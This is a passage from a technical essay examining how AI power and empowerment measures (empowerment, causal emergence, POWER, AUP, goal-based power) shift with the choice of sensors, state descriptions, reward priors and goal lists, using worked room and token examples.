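The inequality holds for every mix of actions, including the one that is best for the coarse sensor. With that mix, the fine sensor does at least as well as the coarse one, and it may do better with its own best mix. So the fine sensor's capacity is at least as high as the coarse sensor's.

For a given mix of actions, the information stays the same only if $I(A;S' \mid Z)$ is zero, meaning that once the coarse reading $Z$ is known, the extra detail adds no information about the action. Statisticians then call $Z$ sufficient for $A$. A sensor that ignores the faulty lamps meets this condition, because chance alone sets them.

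Keeping capacity unchanged is less demanding, because the best mix of actions may leave some out. Suppose lever 1 opens door A, lever 2 opens B or C with equal probability, and lever 3 opens A or B with equal probability. The best mix uses levers 1 and 2 equally often and never uses lever 3, which gives 1 bit. It still gives 1 bit if the sensor lumps B and C together. But if an agent uses only levers 2 and 3, half the time each, the coarser sensor cuts the information about which lever it used from 0.5 bits to 0.31. A coarser sensor can therefore leave empowerment unchanged but lose information for agents that act differently.

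An effect contributes to an agent's empowerment only if the agent can both cause and perceive it. *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (Chen and Prokopenko, 2024) illustrates this with a robot and a box. The robot's pushes don't count towards its empowerment if it cannot sense where the box is, and the box's position doesn't count if the robot can see the box but cannot move it.

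When an agent has four actions that lead to four different rooms, two on each floor, it has 2 bits of empowerment with a sensor that distinguishes rooms and 1 bit with a sensor that distinguishes only floors. The lower score need not mislead anyone who uses the same sensor throughout, but the choice of sensor can also change which of two states scores higher. Suppose room P has four exits, which lead to the four rooms on the ground floor, and room Q has two exits, one to the ground floor and one upstairs. P has 2 bits and Q has 1 with the room sensor, but with the floor sensor P drops to 0 while Q still has 1.

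| Sensor | Room P | Room Q |
|---|---|---|
| Reports the room | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| Reports only the floor | 0 bits | 1 bit |

The ranking flips even though both rows satisfy the inequality. The inequality compares one state under two sensors, so it does not determine which of two states loses more when the sensor changes.

There is a limit to the loss, however. If the coarse sensor never puts more than $k$ fine readings in one group, then $I(A;S' \mid Z)$ is at most $\log_2 k$, so no state's empowerment can fall by more than $\log_2 k$ bits. A lead of more than $\log_2 k$ bits under the fine sensor therefore survives the change. Room P led by 1 bit, but the ground-floor group has four rooms, so P could lose up to 2 bits. A modeller can make this check without recomputing any capacities. (For continuous readings $k$ is infinite, and the amount of noise matters instead.)

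Whether P or Q really offers more depends partly on what the sensor stands for. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, want a measure of this kind to depend on an agent's embodiment, meaning its body, sensors and means of acting. In their simulated block world, agents with different bodies built visibly different structures while pursuing the same measure. On this view, if a robot's only sensor detects floors, then 0 bits for room P is a fact about the robot. But if a modeller records only floors in order to save memory, the modeller learns nothing about the robot from that value. The agent's own sensors can also be the wrong ones for judging its effect on others. For example, the measure does not count a program's ability to open a dam if the program receives no signal about whether the dam is open.

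### Coarser descriptions of the start

Empowerment also depends on which starting situations the modeller treats as the same state. Suppose a panel has two switches. In some rooms the left switch lights a red lamp and the right switch lights a blue one, and in other rooms the wiring is reversed. In either kind of room the agent has 1 bit of empowerment, because each switch lights a different lamp. If the modeller merges the two kinds of room into one starting state, with each kind equally likely, then each switch lights red half the time and blue half the time. The colour no longer depends on the switch, so empowerment is 0 bits.

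If nine rooms in ten have the usual wiring, the merged state has 0.53 bits of empowerment. Room R has the same score when its exits misfire one time in ten, but in the merged state the exits are reliable and only the description is incomplete.

Salge and colleagues have separate names for these quantities. Context-free empowerment averages the effects of each action over all states of the world and then computes one capacity. State-dependent empowerment computes a capacity for each state and then averages these. Contextual empowerment lies between them, for an agent that knows roughly where it is, such as north or south of a landmark. If $R$ is the state of the world and $K$ the context, then

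$$\mathfrak{E}_{\text{free}} \;\le\; \mathfrak{E}(K) \;\le\; \mathfrak{E}(R).$$

If the wirings are equally common, the left-hand side is 0 and the right-hand side is 1. In this example, the coarsest context that loses nothing is the wiring alone. According to Chen and Prokopenko, an agent that uses empowerment to decide where to go needs a context-dependent version, because the context-free version does not distinguish between states of the environment.

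In *Representation Learning and Skill Discovery with Empowerment*, Levy, Allievi and Konidaris (2025) prove a related result for agents that learn their own descriptions. An encoder turns each observation into a representation, and the agent chooses its actions from the representation alone. The representation is a sufficient statistic if the rest of the observation would not help predict the next observation, given the action. (The coarse reading discussed earlier was sufficient in a different sense, for identifying the action.) They prove that no encoder gives higher average empowerment than one that outputs sufficient statistics.

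The proof has three steps. First, telling the agent which of the merged situations it started in cannot lower the average information, because a mixture of channels carries at most the average of what they carry separately. Second, a policy that uses the sufficient statistic can reproduce whatever the agent did with the coarser representation. Third, the agent can now choose the best set of skills for each starting point, which cannot lower the average information either.

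Levy and colleagues illustrate this with an agent in a square room. If the encoder gives every position the same representation, the skills "move right" and "move down" end in overlapping regions, because the agent could have started anywhere. The agent must also use the same skills in opposite corners, where several may end against the same wall. An earlier proof used the true state of the world as the upper limit. An agent may never be able to work out that state from its observations, but an encoder can reach the limit set by a sufficient statistic.

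The raw observation is a sufficient statistic in this setting, so the theorem applies in both directions between it and any shorter sufficient statistic. Adding an irrelevant detail such as carpet colour to the starting description therefore leaves average empowerment unchanged. But the theorem keeps the final observation fixed, so it helps a modeller describe the start only after someone has chosen the sensor for the results.

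The theorem also concerns only the average. Suppose the switches work in one room and do nothing in another, where the lamp is always red. Empowerment is 1 bit in the first room and 0 bits in the second. Merging the rooms with equal weights gives both a score of 0.32 bits, which is below their average of 0.5 but well above the second room's true value. Someone who audits the second room with the merged model would wrongly conclude that its occupant has some control over the lamp.

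Estimates can also violate the ordering. Levy and colleagues trained neural networks to find skills in a room where half of each observation was noise. An agent that used the raw observation reached 4.6 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), and one that used a learned representation reached 7.6. The raw observation cannot do worse in theory, but the learned representation made good skills easier to find. A rise in the estimate after re-encoding may therefore reflect better training instead of more control.

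### When merging seems to add information

Some researchers have found that merging states can raise an information score, which seems to contradict the data-processing inequality. Hoel (2016) calls this causal emergence in *When the map is better than the territory*. Hoel's score, effective information, is the mutual information between the state an experimenter sets a system to and the state that follows, when the experimenter sets each state on the list equally often.

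One of Hoel's examples has four states. From any of the first three, the system moves to one of those three at random, and from the fourth it stays where it is. The effective information is 0.81 bits. If the modeller merges the first three states into one, each of the two remaining states always leads to itself, and the effective information rises to 1 bit.

The merger changes two things at once. It makes the description coarser, and it also changes how often the experimenter tries each state. With four states, the fourth gets a quarter of the trials, but with two groups it gets half. Computing the score for each combination separates the two effects:

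| Share of trials for the fourth state | Four states | Two groups |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 0.81 bits | 0.81 bits |
| One half | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Merging the first three states changes nothing within a row, because movement among them is random and does not depend on which of them came before. The whole gain comes from moving down a row. Hoel likewise describes choosing a coarser model as a way to "warp" the distribution of interventions. This gain does not contradict the data-processing inequality, which holds that distribution fixed.

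Empowerment uses the best distribution for each description, so it cannot show causal emergence. The capacity of the four-state system is 1 bit both before and after the merger. In another of Hoel's examples, six of eight states lead to any of the eight at random, and the other two each lead back to themselves. Dropping the six noisy states raises effective information from 0.63 bits to 1 bit. The capacity of the full system is about 1.25 bits, which an experimenter reaches by trying a noisy state about one time in five. Hoel notes that no choice of model can raise effective information above the channel capacity.

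*Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023) reports critics' objection that there is no empirical reason to prefer the equal weighting to other distributions. *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022) tested many measures with several distributions and found only one combination without emergence, which was overall effective information with the frequencies at which states actually occur. This result follows from the inequality, because with those frequencies a group's frequency is the sum of its members' frequencies.

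In *Causal Emergence 2.0*, Hoel (2025) defends letting the distribution differ between descriptions. Otherwise, a scientist studying a light switch would have to weight its positions by the number of atoms in each. Merging also produces gains under Hoel's newer theory when the distributions match, but for a different reason. In its information-theoretic form, the new score is mutual information divided by $\log_2 n$, where $n$ is the number of states. In the top row of the table, merging halves the divisor, so the score rises from $0.81/2 \approx 0.41$ to $0.81/1$.

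People who compute empowerment can make the same change by accident if they report it as a fraction of the maximum that the sensor allows. A coarser sensor has a lower maximum, so switching to one can raise the fraction, even though it cannot raise empowerment measured in bits. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) treats the selection of a coarse-graining as part of the theory of causal emergence. Doing the same would help here, so a published score should come with the sensor and the starting descriptions used to compute it.

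### Influence that serves no goal

An agent can also have a perfectly good sensor and use it to register things that nobody cares about. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues study this problem for a robot that assists a person. The person has one of $N$ possible goals, and the robot does not know which. Their central quantity, goal revelation, is the mutual information between the person's goal $G$ and the trajectory $\xi$, the whole sequence of states that follows. They prove that

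$$B(s) \;\le\; I(G;\xi \mid s) \;\le\; I(A \to \xi \mid s) \;\le\; \mathfrak{E}(s).$$

The lower bound on the left, $B(s)$, rises with the person's ability to attain goals, as measured by Heitzig and Potham's goal-based power metric. If the person usually attains whatever goal they pursue, an observer can usually guess the goal from what happened. Fano's inequality converts the accuracy of such guesses into a minimum number of bits. This step assumes that the goals are equally likely beforehand and that no trajectory satisfies two of them.

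The third term, the directed information, is what the person's actions transmit to later states, counted step by step. Goals affect the world only through actions, so the trajectory cannot reveal more about the goal than the actions transmit. Empowerment is the largest value that the directed information could take under any behaviour. (In this version the person can react to events along the way, and the sensor registers the full trajectory.)

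None of the inequalities holds in reverse. In one example, a person stands in a hub with four doors, and each goal is to enter a particular room. There is also a board with seven switches. The person has three steps, and the robot chooses whether the doors or the switches respond to them. If the switches respond, the person can flip any one of the seven or wait, which gives eight options at each step and $3\log_2 8 = 9$ bits of empowerment. If the doors respond, the person can enter one of four rooms at any of the three steps or stay put, which gives 13 trajectories and $\log_2 13 \approx 3.70$ bits.

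| | Switches respond | Doors respond |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment, full state | 9 bits | 3.70 bits |
| Empowerment, location only | 0 bits | 3.70 bits |
| Goal revelation | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Chance of attaining the goal | 0 | 1 |

A robot that maximises the person's empowerment would lock the doors and turn on the switches. The gap between this option's score and the alternative's widens as the number of steps grows. With 30 steps, this option would score 90 bits and the alternative 6.9 bits, although a person with four possible goals never needs more than 2 bits to pursue them.

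The second row of the table is an addition to their example and repeats the result for rooms P and Q. A sensor that registers only the person's location groups all the switch settings together, which reverses the ranking. A coarser sensor can therefore correct the empowerment ranking here, but whoever chooses the sensor has to know that the person cares about rooms and not about switches. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues make the same point with a person who cares whether a room is clean, but not where each speck of dust lies.

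Another comparison used 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. In every state, eight actions led with random probabilities to five outcomes, and each outcome was one of the person's goals. Empowerment averaged 0.585 bits, goal revelation 0.497 and the floor 0.274. Empowerment and revelation agreed on the best state in 57.8% of environments, and revelation and the floor agreed in 41.8%. Two scores would agree by chance in 2%, so these scores are clearly related, but the best state by one is often not the best by another. The rank correlation between empowerment and revelation fell as the environments grew, from 0.86 with three outcomes and four actions to 0.70 with eight outcomes and twelve actions.

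These environments make agreement more likely. Every outcome is a goal someone could have, so there is nothing like the board of switches, and the person knows what each action does.

### When relabelling should change the score

If the person does not know what the actions do, the trajectory can carry information about the goal even if the person never achieves it. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues imagine an interface for two goals that delivers the intended one 90% of the time and otherwise fails in a way that reveals nothing about the goal. The trajectory carries 0.9 bits about the goal. If the two results are swapped, a person who pursues either goal gets the other one 90% of the time. The trajectory still carries 0.9 bits, because an observer who knows about the swap can infer the goal from the result just as well. But the person's chance of success drops from 0.9 to 0 for both goals, and the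 floor drops from 0.53 bits to 0.

The same holds for any number of goals under any permutation that moves every goal, as long as the goals are equally likely and, before the change, pursuing one never attained another by accident. By another of their bounds, an interface that always delivers one of four outcomes, but never the one the person wants, still carries at least $\log_2(4/3)$, or about 0.42 bits, of information about the goal.

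Relabelling is harmless when the labels are arbitrary. In research on skill discovery, a robot teaches itself a set of distinct behaviours and numbers them. Swapping the numbers of behaviours 17 and 42 doesn't change what the robot can do, so it shouldn't change the robot's score. The labels on a person's goals aren't arbitrary, because each one is tied to what the person wants.

A measure of power should stay the same when a modeller consistently renames goals, outcomes and controls, because this only rewrites the model. An assistant that rewires the controls without changing the person's habits and wishes has changed the world, but empowerment stays the same in this case too. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues cite Reddy and colleagues' observation that randomly permuting the keys of an assistive interface does not change how much information commands carry about the next state. To address this,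 Reddy and colleagues reward interfaces through which people give less noisy commands, assuming that a confusing layout makes commands noisier. Measuring how often people would attain their goals requires a list of goals but not this assumption.

Adding a list of goals does not make a measure react to the permuted keyboard if the measure assumes optimal behaviour. POWER makes this assumption, and an optimal policy uses the new keys, so POWER is unchanged too. The drop to zero in Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' example occurs because they hold the person's behaviour fixed, so the person keeps pressing the old keys. Someone who learned the new layout would regain all the lost ability. To react to the permutation, a measure needs a model of how the person actually behaves, including how long they have had to practise.

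## Choosing the reward prior or the list of goals

POWER is an average over goals, so whoever computes it has to say which goals the agent might have and how likely each one is. An IID prior over states gives no state special treatment, but it still depends on which states the modeller lists. Turner and colleagues note that the uniform version is the maximum-entropy distribution, which people often take to mean that it assumes the least, but a modeller with a different list of states gets a different maximum-entropy prior. The two priors can rank the same pair of rooms in opposite orders.

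### Shapes and colours

Suppose each outcome in the building is now a token that the agent keeps for good. In Room L, the agent can choose a red, blue, green or yellow circle. In Room R, it can choose a white square or a white triangle.

One modeller draws an independent uniform reward for each of the six tokens. The POWER of L is the expected maximum of four draws, 4/5, and the POWER of R is the expected maximum of two, 2/3. A second modeller thinks only shape matters and draws one reward for each shape. All four circles now have the same reward, so the POWER of L drops to 1/2, while the POWER of R stays at 2/3.

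A third modeller thinks that both features matter and makes the reward a weighted sum, with weight $w$ on a uniform reward for the shape and $1-w$ on a uniform reward for the colour. In L the agent can choose only the colour, and in R it can choose only the shape, so

$$\text{POWER}(L) = \tfrac12 w + \tfrac45(1-w), \qquad \text{POWER}(R) = \tfrac23 w + \tfrac12(1-w).$$

The two are equal when $w = 9/14$, or about 0.64. Below that weight L scores higher, and above it R does.

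| What the rewards depend on | Room L | Room R |
|---|---|---|
| Each token separately | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Shape only | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Colour only | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Shape and colour, equal weights | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| Shape and colour, with 9/14 on shape | 0.61 | 0.61 |

This difficulty closely resembles what philosophers call the partition problem. Under the principle of indifference, people give equal probabilities to possibilities when they have no reason to favour one, but the result depends on how they divide the possibilities up. Someone who knows only that a ball is red, blue or green can give "red" a probability of 1/3 by listing the colours, or 1/2 by listing "red" and "not red". Similarly, in the building, the probability that the token the agent wants most is a circle is 2/3 under the IID prior over tokens and 1/3 under the prior over shapes, although the two modellers have the same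 information about the agent.

Switching from states to features helps only if someone can defend the list of features. Suppose a modeller gives every feature equal weight and its own independent rewards. With one feature for shape and one for colour, L wins. If the modeller instead describes shape by four features, such as corners, height, width and area, and the square and the triangle differ in all four, R wins by 0.566 to 0.560. (Two or three shape features are not enough. They give shape more weight, but averaging several independent rewards also narrows the gap between the square and the triangle.)

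### Priors that survive a split

A modeller can add detail to a coarse list of states without changing POWER, provided the rewards stay attached to the coarse list. Under a lifted prior, each group of fine states has a reward $\bar r$ drawn from any bounded prior, and every fine state gets the reward of its group, so that $r(s) = \bar r(c(s))$, where $c(s)$ is the group containing $s$. If the grouping is a bisimulation, meaning that for every action the states in a group have the same probabilities of moving into each group, then every fine state has the same POWER as its group.

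The proof works one reward function at a time. Let $V_n(s)$ be the best discounted total that the agent can collect over $n$ steps from $s$, and let $\bar V_n$ be the same quantity in the coarse model. Both are zero when $n = 0$. Suppose they agree for some $n$, meaning that $V_n(s) = \bar V_n(c(s))$ for every $s$. Then

$$V_{n+1}(s) = r(s) + \gamma \max_a \sum_{G} P(G \mid s,a)\, \bar V_n(G),$$

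where the sum runs over groups and $P(G \mid s,a)$ is the total probability of moving into group $G$. Everything on the right depends on $s$ only through its group, so the two models also agree for $n+1$. As $n$ grows, both sides approach the optimal values. Subtracting the current reward and averaging over the prior then gives the same POWER in both models. Splitting an outcome into selectable copies also adds actions, but in the coarse model these are duplicates, which do not change the maximum.

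An IID prior on the fine states lacks this property. For example, grouping the three coat pegs is a bisimulation because all three are permanent, but independent rewards for the pegs give room L a POWER of 3/4, where the single storeroom has 1/2. Under the lifted prior, room L has a POWER of 1/2 however many pegs there are. The faulty lamps in y and z also stop mattering, because a lottery between two copies with the same reward is worth that reward.

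The result does not determine which coarse list to start from. All six tokens are permanent, so a modeller could group them all as "token". With no rewards or labels to distinguish them, that grouping is also a bisimulation, and every prior lifted from it gives L and R the same POWER.

### Similar outcomes with similar rewards

Lifting requires a yes-or-no decision about whether two outcomes count as the same. Often the truth lies in between, as with two rooms that differ only in their view. A modeller can express this by drawing correlated rewards. Let two outcomes have standard normal rewards $X$ and $Y$ with correlation $\rho$. The larger of two numbers is their average plus half the gap between them. The average has an expected value of zero. The gap is normal with variance $2(1-\rho)$, and a normal variable centred on zero has a mean absolute value of $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ times its standard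 deviation. Therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(X,Y)] = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{\pi}}.$$

A single outcome has an expected reward of zero, so this is what the second outcome adds. It adds 0.56 when the rewards are independent, 0.40 at a correlation of 0.5, and nothing at a correlation of 1. Perfect copies therefore count as one outcome, without a separate rule for merging them. (Turner and colleagues define POWER for bounded rewards, which guarantees that the average exists. Normal rewards have no bounds, but in a finite model their average exists anyway.)

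Because of the square root, near-copies add more than their high correlation suggests. At a correlation of 0.99, the second outcome still adds 0.056, a tenth of what an independent one would. But correlation makes the ranking harder to overturn. If every pair of pegs has correlation $\rho$ and y and z are independent, three pegs put L ahead of R only when $\rho$ is below 5/9. L needs 17 pegs to get ahead at a correlation of 0.9, and tens of millions at 0.99.

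Random copies also lower the agent's gain less when their rewards are correlated. When y and z each have a lamp, each of the agent's two options is worth the average of two rewards, and the gain from choosing between the options is $\sqrt{(1+\rho)/(2\pi)}$. This rises from 0.40 when the copies' rewards are independent to 0.56 when they are identical, which is the same as the gain without lamps.

The modeller has to supply the correlations, and could derive them from a list of features or from a distance between states. With features, under the weighted sum above, two circles of different colours have a correlation of $w^2/(w^2+(1-w)^2)$, which is 0.76 at the weight where L and R tie. With a distance $\delta$, the modeller could, for example, set $\rho = e^{-\delta}$, which would reuse the similarity function that Krakovna and colleagues proposed for reachability. Either way, the modeller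 has to state how alike two outcomes are, which is easier to discuss and vary than a decision left implicit in the list of states.

### Counting permutations instead of choosing a prior

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that POWER is sensitive to the prior. If the prior assigns probability 1 to the agent wanting to be in one particular state, that state has the highest possible POWER, even if it is a shutdown state from which the agent can reach nothing else. They responded with the theorem that compares states without fixing a prior, which favoured R in the original building and L once x had three copies.

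The orbit of a prior, or of a single reward function, is the set of all the ways to rearrange it among the states. For example, the reward function that pays 1 for the white square and 0 for everything else has an orbit of six members, one for each token. L is the better room under four of them, and R is better under the other two.

The general argument swaps the rewards of the square and the red circle, and those of the triangle and the blue circle. Any reward function that favoured R now favours L, because the reward of the best token in R has moved to L. Different functions stay different after the swap, so in every orbit at least as many members favour L as favour R. The argument requires counting the rearrangements equally, but not choosing a prior. Turner and colleagues point out in a footnote that people may be more likely to specify some members of an orbit than others.

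The set of possible goals must also be closed under the swap, meaning that the swap turns every possible goal into another possible goal. This fails for an agent that cares only about shape. Swapping the square with the red circle turns "wants a square" into "wants a red circle but no other circle", which is not a preference about shape. Only two of the six goals in the orbit of "wants a square" depend on shape alone, and both favour R. The orbit of "wants a circle" has 15 goals, since any four of the six tokens could carry the reward. Only the original depends on shape alone, and it favours L. So when goals concern only shape, rearranging rewards among states no longer gives either room a majority in every orbit.

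Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, explicitly cover restricted sets of goals. They study procedures that take a setting, such as a reward function, and choose between a set of outcomes $A$ and a set $B$. Suppose that $n$ permutations each turn any setting that leads to $A$ into one that leads to $B$, that the new settings are all allowed, and that no two of them coincide. Then in every orbit, at least $n$ times as many allowed settings lead to $B$ as to $A$. Their first example is Pac-Man with three possible endings: dying to a ghost, eating a cherry or eating an apple. Utilities of 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these endings in six ways. Death is the best ending in two of them, and staying alive is better in the other four.

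This version also works for features, as long as the permutations rearrange features. Suppose circle, square and triangle each have one reward. Any order that puts the circle first will favour R if the circle swaps places with either of the other shapes. R is now favoured by two to one, whereas L was favoured by two to one when the permutations rearranged tokens.

Turner and Tadepalli apply their result to both kinds of goal in *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which the player explores a temple. If the reward can be any function of the final screen and the agent maximises it, $n$ is the number of screens that require leaving the first room divided by the number that don't, rounded down. It is very large, since screens also show points and inventory. It also depends on what the game displays, so adding a counter that ran only outside the first room would multiply $n$ without letting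 the player reach any more of the temple.

If the reward instead adds up fixed values for keys, swords, torches and amulets, there are only four numbers to rearrange. Turner and Tadepalli consider a training method that can explore the first room, which contains a key, and three more rooms, which contain a sword. If every item has a different positive value and the trained agent stays in the first room, the key must be worth more than the sword. Swapping the two values would make the agent leave to get the sword. This shows a tendency to leave, but the guaranteed ratio of leaving to staying is now one to one.

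The argument fails for some choices of features. Suppose each goal assigns a value to coins and a value to stamps, and the agent loses some of each in every outcome behind L and gains some of each in every outcome behind R. An agent that assigns negative values to both prefers L, and still does if the two values are swapped. If the only feature is whether the agent is still running, there is one preference for shutdown and one against it, no matter how much a running agent could do. The count also changes if goals are about whole histories.

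### How AUP chose its auxiliary rewards

An AUP penalty uses a finite sample of goals, which its designers have drawn in two ways. In the 2019 gridworlds, Turner and colleagues used random reward functions, which amounted to draws from an IID prior over states. They argued that if different goals had unrelated attainable utilities, it would take an enormous number of draws to get one that resembled "don't have side effects". Only five functions were enough, which they took as evidence that the ability to achieve one goal usually goes with the ability to achieve others.

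Turner and colleagues also ran relative reachability, whose goals are single states. It passed three of the five tests, and AUP passed all five. This is weak evidence about the choice of auxiliary rewards, because the two methods also differed in their baselines and in whether they penalized gains. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests if it used AUP's baseline and penalized gains. They also speculated that a few auxiliary goals related to the task would work in partially observable environments. In their example, an agent first learns to handle vases, clean and make widgets, and is then penalized for anything that affects those abilities.

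Giving each state its own random reward was not practical in larger worlds. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) used SafeLife, a set of game levels based on Conway's Game of Life, where cells on a grid live or die depending on how many live neighbours they have. SafeLife has billions of states, compared with dozens in the gridworlds, so an agent could never gather enough experience to learn the attainable utility of a reward function that varies arbitrarily from state to state.

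They therefore used a neural network, an autoencoder, to find a simpler description. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps, and the autoencoder learned to compress a shrunken greyscale version of the game screen into a single number and to reconstruct the screen from it. That number was the only auxiliary reward. The agent spent the next million steps learning how much of this reward it could obtain, and the remaining 3.9 million learning its task with the AUP penalty. As a control, Turner and colleagues replaced the autoencoder with a random weighted sum of the shrunken screen's pixels.

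The agent had to build or remove certain patterns, and its side effects were the changes it caused to green cells that the task reward ignored. The table compares these with the side effects of an agent trained on the task reward alone using PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

| Task | Side effects with the learned encoding | Side effects with random pixel weights |
|---|---|---|
| Build, few green cells | 28% of PPO's | Slightly below PPO's |
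| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same as PPO's |
| Build, more green cells | 63% | Slightly more than with the encoding |
| Build, new cells appearing at random | 39% | 52% |

The learned encoding did better on every task, so it matters which function of the screen serves as the reward. This may be because a reward that follows the main regularities of the screen is closer to what people care about, or just because it is easier to learn. When the encoding had more than one dimension, each auxiliary reward was a random weighted sum of the dimensions, and side effects mostly went up. Turner and colleagues found that these rewards were harder to learn. The results also varied with the randomly generated levels. In a separate set of runs on the first task, the same design left just over half of PPO's side effects rather than 28%.

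Using more auxiliary rewards had helped in the gridworlds, but in SafeLife one auxiliary reward worked well, and four or eight did worse. This surprised Turner and colleagues, who left the reason open. A penalty built on one reward function poorly estimates an average over goals, so its success cannot support any particular prior. That success does fit their hypothesis that destroying patterns lowers the attainable utility of most reward functions at once.

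The choice of auxiliary rewards matters most for changes the agent cannot quickly undo, because it hardly affects the penalty for other changes. Suppose the agent can with certainty get from either of two states to the other within $k$ steps. Turner and colleagues prove that, for any reward function with values between 0 and 1, the attainable utilities of the two states differ by at most $1-\gamma^k$ times the largest possible value. For five steps, this limit is 14% at SafeLife's discount factor of 0.97 and 2% at the gridworlds' 0.996.

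Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety research podcast AXRP, suggested to Turner that AUP needs roughly the right space of reward functions, since nobody wants side effects defined by the position of every air molecule. Turner replied that auxiliary goals in the same format as the task reward should generally work. That leaves the choice to whoever wrote the task reward, who has usually thought about which objects and features matter for the task. But side effects often involve things the task reward leaves out, such as SafeLife's green cells.

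### Power as a count of attainable goals

In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) replace the prior over rewards with a list of goals. They want to measure how much power people have so that an AI system could try to preserve or increase it. A goal is a set of states, and a person attains it by reaching any state in the set. The list can be any length, as long as every state belongs to at least one goal.

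The capability $C_g(s)$ is the discounted probability that a person in state $s$ who pursues goal $g$ will attain it. It is based on a model of how people actually behave, including their mistakes, whereas POWER assumes an optimal policy. Heitzig and Potham state six conditions for this quantity, but the conditions don't determine its exact form. They considered adding axioms about refining the model, which would have directly addressed how the quantity depends on the choice of states. Because those axioms needed complicated notation, they settled for the simplest form that met the other conditions.

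Their axioms for combining capabilities into one score say more. The score may depend only on how many goals have each level of capability, and it must rise continuously with each one. If a goal is equally attainable in two situations, its level must not affect which situation ranks higher. Adding an unattainable goal must change nothing. Together these force the score to be an increasing function of a sum with one term for each goal. Three further axioms fix the rest:

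- Shifting capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one must raise the score, so that two certain options count for more than two coin tosses.
- Delaying all goals equally must not change which of two situations ranks higher.
- When two independent situations exist side by side and each goal combines one from each, their scores must add up.

The only formula that satisfies all of them, apart from the choice of unit, is

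$$I(s) = \log_2 \sum_{g} C_g(s)^{\zeta}, \qquad \zeta > 1.$$

A person who can attain any one of $k$ goals for certain scores $\log_2 k$ bits. Heitzig and Potham suggest $\zeta = 2$ for symmetry. With that value, a person with no control, for whom each of the $k$ goals comes about with probability $1/k$ whatever they do, scores $-\log_2 k$ bits.

The first axiom treats every goal on the list alike, so the result depends on what is listed as one goal. Suppose the list includes only goals about final outcomes, there is no discounting, and the person makes no mistakes. With one goal for each outcome, L has 0 bits and R has 1. If the list has a goal for each of the three coat pegs instead of one for the storeroom, L has $\log_2 3$, or about 1.58 bits.

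The behaviour model is also sensitive to the pegs. Suppose people choose with some noise, so that someone who wants one of $k$ options picks it with probability $9/(8+k)$, or nine times in ten when there are two. With $\zeta = 2$, R now scores 0.70 bits. L overtakes it at three pegs, scores highest at eight, and falls below R again beyond 32, because so many pegs make it hard to hit the right one. Heitzig and Potham derive the same pattern for menus and count it as an advantage, since it would stop a robot from overwhelming people with options, but it is an advantage only if people care which option they get.

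Since goals are sets, a modeller can avoid both effects by putting all the copies in one goal. The probability of reaching "the storeroom, on any peg" doesn't depend on how many pegs the model lists, provided the modelled person behaves the same way towards the storeroom in each version. A lifted prior similarly keeps POWER from depending on the number of copies.

### Deriving the goals from the states

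Heitzig and Potham see the danger in a freely chosen list. In an appendix they warn that it can distort the score, or let someone manipulate it, because some goals come in many more variants than others and some are much broader than others. Their proposal is to make the list a "canonical" function of the model's state space. If the possible paths through the model form a tree, every single state becomes a goal. Assuming that people pursue a distant state one step at a time, the score follows from a recursion:

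$$2^{I(s)} = 1 + \gamma_h^{\zeta} \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s)^{\zeta}\, 2^{I(s')}.$$

Here $p(s' \mid s)$ is the probability that a person in $s$ reaches $s'$ next if they try, and $\gamma_h$ is the discount factor for goals. The 1 stands for the goal of being in $s$, which the person has already attained.

The building is a tree, so it can serve as a test. We assume $\zeta = 2$, no discounting and, as before, a person who makes no mistakes. A final outcome has no successors, so its sum is 1 and its score is 0 bits. Room L scores $\log_2(1+1) = 1$ bit, and room R scores $\log_2(1+2) \approx 1.58$ bits.

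| List of states | Room L | Room R |
|---|---|---|
| Original building | 1 bit | 1.58 bits |
| x as three selectable copies | 2 bits | 1.58 bits |
| y and z each as ten random copies | 1 bit | 0.26 bits |
| Two landings recorded on the way from L to x | 2 bits | 1.58 bits |

Each of the three changes reverses the ranking. In the third row, each of 20 outcomes contributes the square of 1/10, so together they add only 0.2 to the sum, whereas the two original outcomes added 2. Exits that misfire one time in ten lower R only to 1.39 bits. The random copies lower R because the axiom that favours reliable options requires $\zeta$ to be greater than 1. At $\zeta = 1$, they would leave R at 1.58 bits. In the last row, L rises because every stop along a corridor counts as a goal, so the person has more power in a model with shorter steps.

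If different paths can lead to the same state, the recursion counts each path as a separate goal. Two routes to the same door then add as much as two doors, even for a person who only wants to get through.

Under this proposal, two people who share a model will get the same score, and neither can raise it by adding goals. But the score now depends on the modeller's list of states instead of their list of goals. Heitzig and Potham mention this risk in their conclusion, where they include the model's "level of granularity" among the things that could go wrong and produce "wishful thinking".

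Heitzig and Potham also suggest replacing the plain sum over goals with an average under a prior, to include what the AI system learns about people's real aims. Weights of 1/3 for each peg would restore L's original score. For random copies, similar weights would make matters worse, because they would multiply the contribution of y and z, already a tenth of its original size, by another tenth.

Listing every possible set of outcomes as a goal avoids the choice between fine and coarse goals, but whether L or R offers more attainable goals still depends on how finely the outcomes are divided. The original building has three final outcomes and seven non-empty sets of them. A person in L can attain the four sets that contain x, and a person in R can attain the six that contain y or z. If three pegs replace x, there are 31 sets, and a person can attain 28 of them from L and 24 from R.

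## Deciding whether time and history belong in the state

The states listed so far record where the agent is, but not the time or how the agent got there. A modeller can add a clock, so that "in y at noon" and "in y at one o'clock" are different states, or a history, which separates "in y after pressing the green button" from "in y after pressing the red button". Some models need these additions to have the Markov property. For example, a model of a shop that closes at six needs a clock, and a model of a lock with a three-digit code needs a record of the digits entered so far. But both additions increase the number of states, which can change a power score even if nothing in the world depends on the time or the history.

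### Adding a clock

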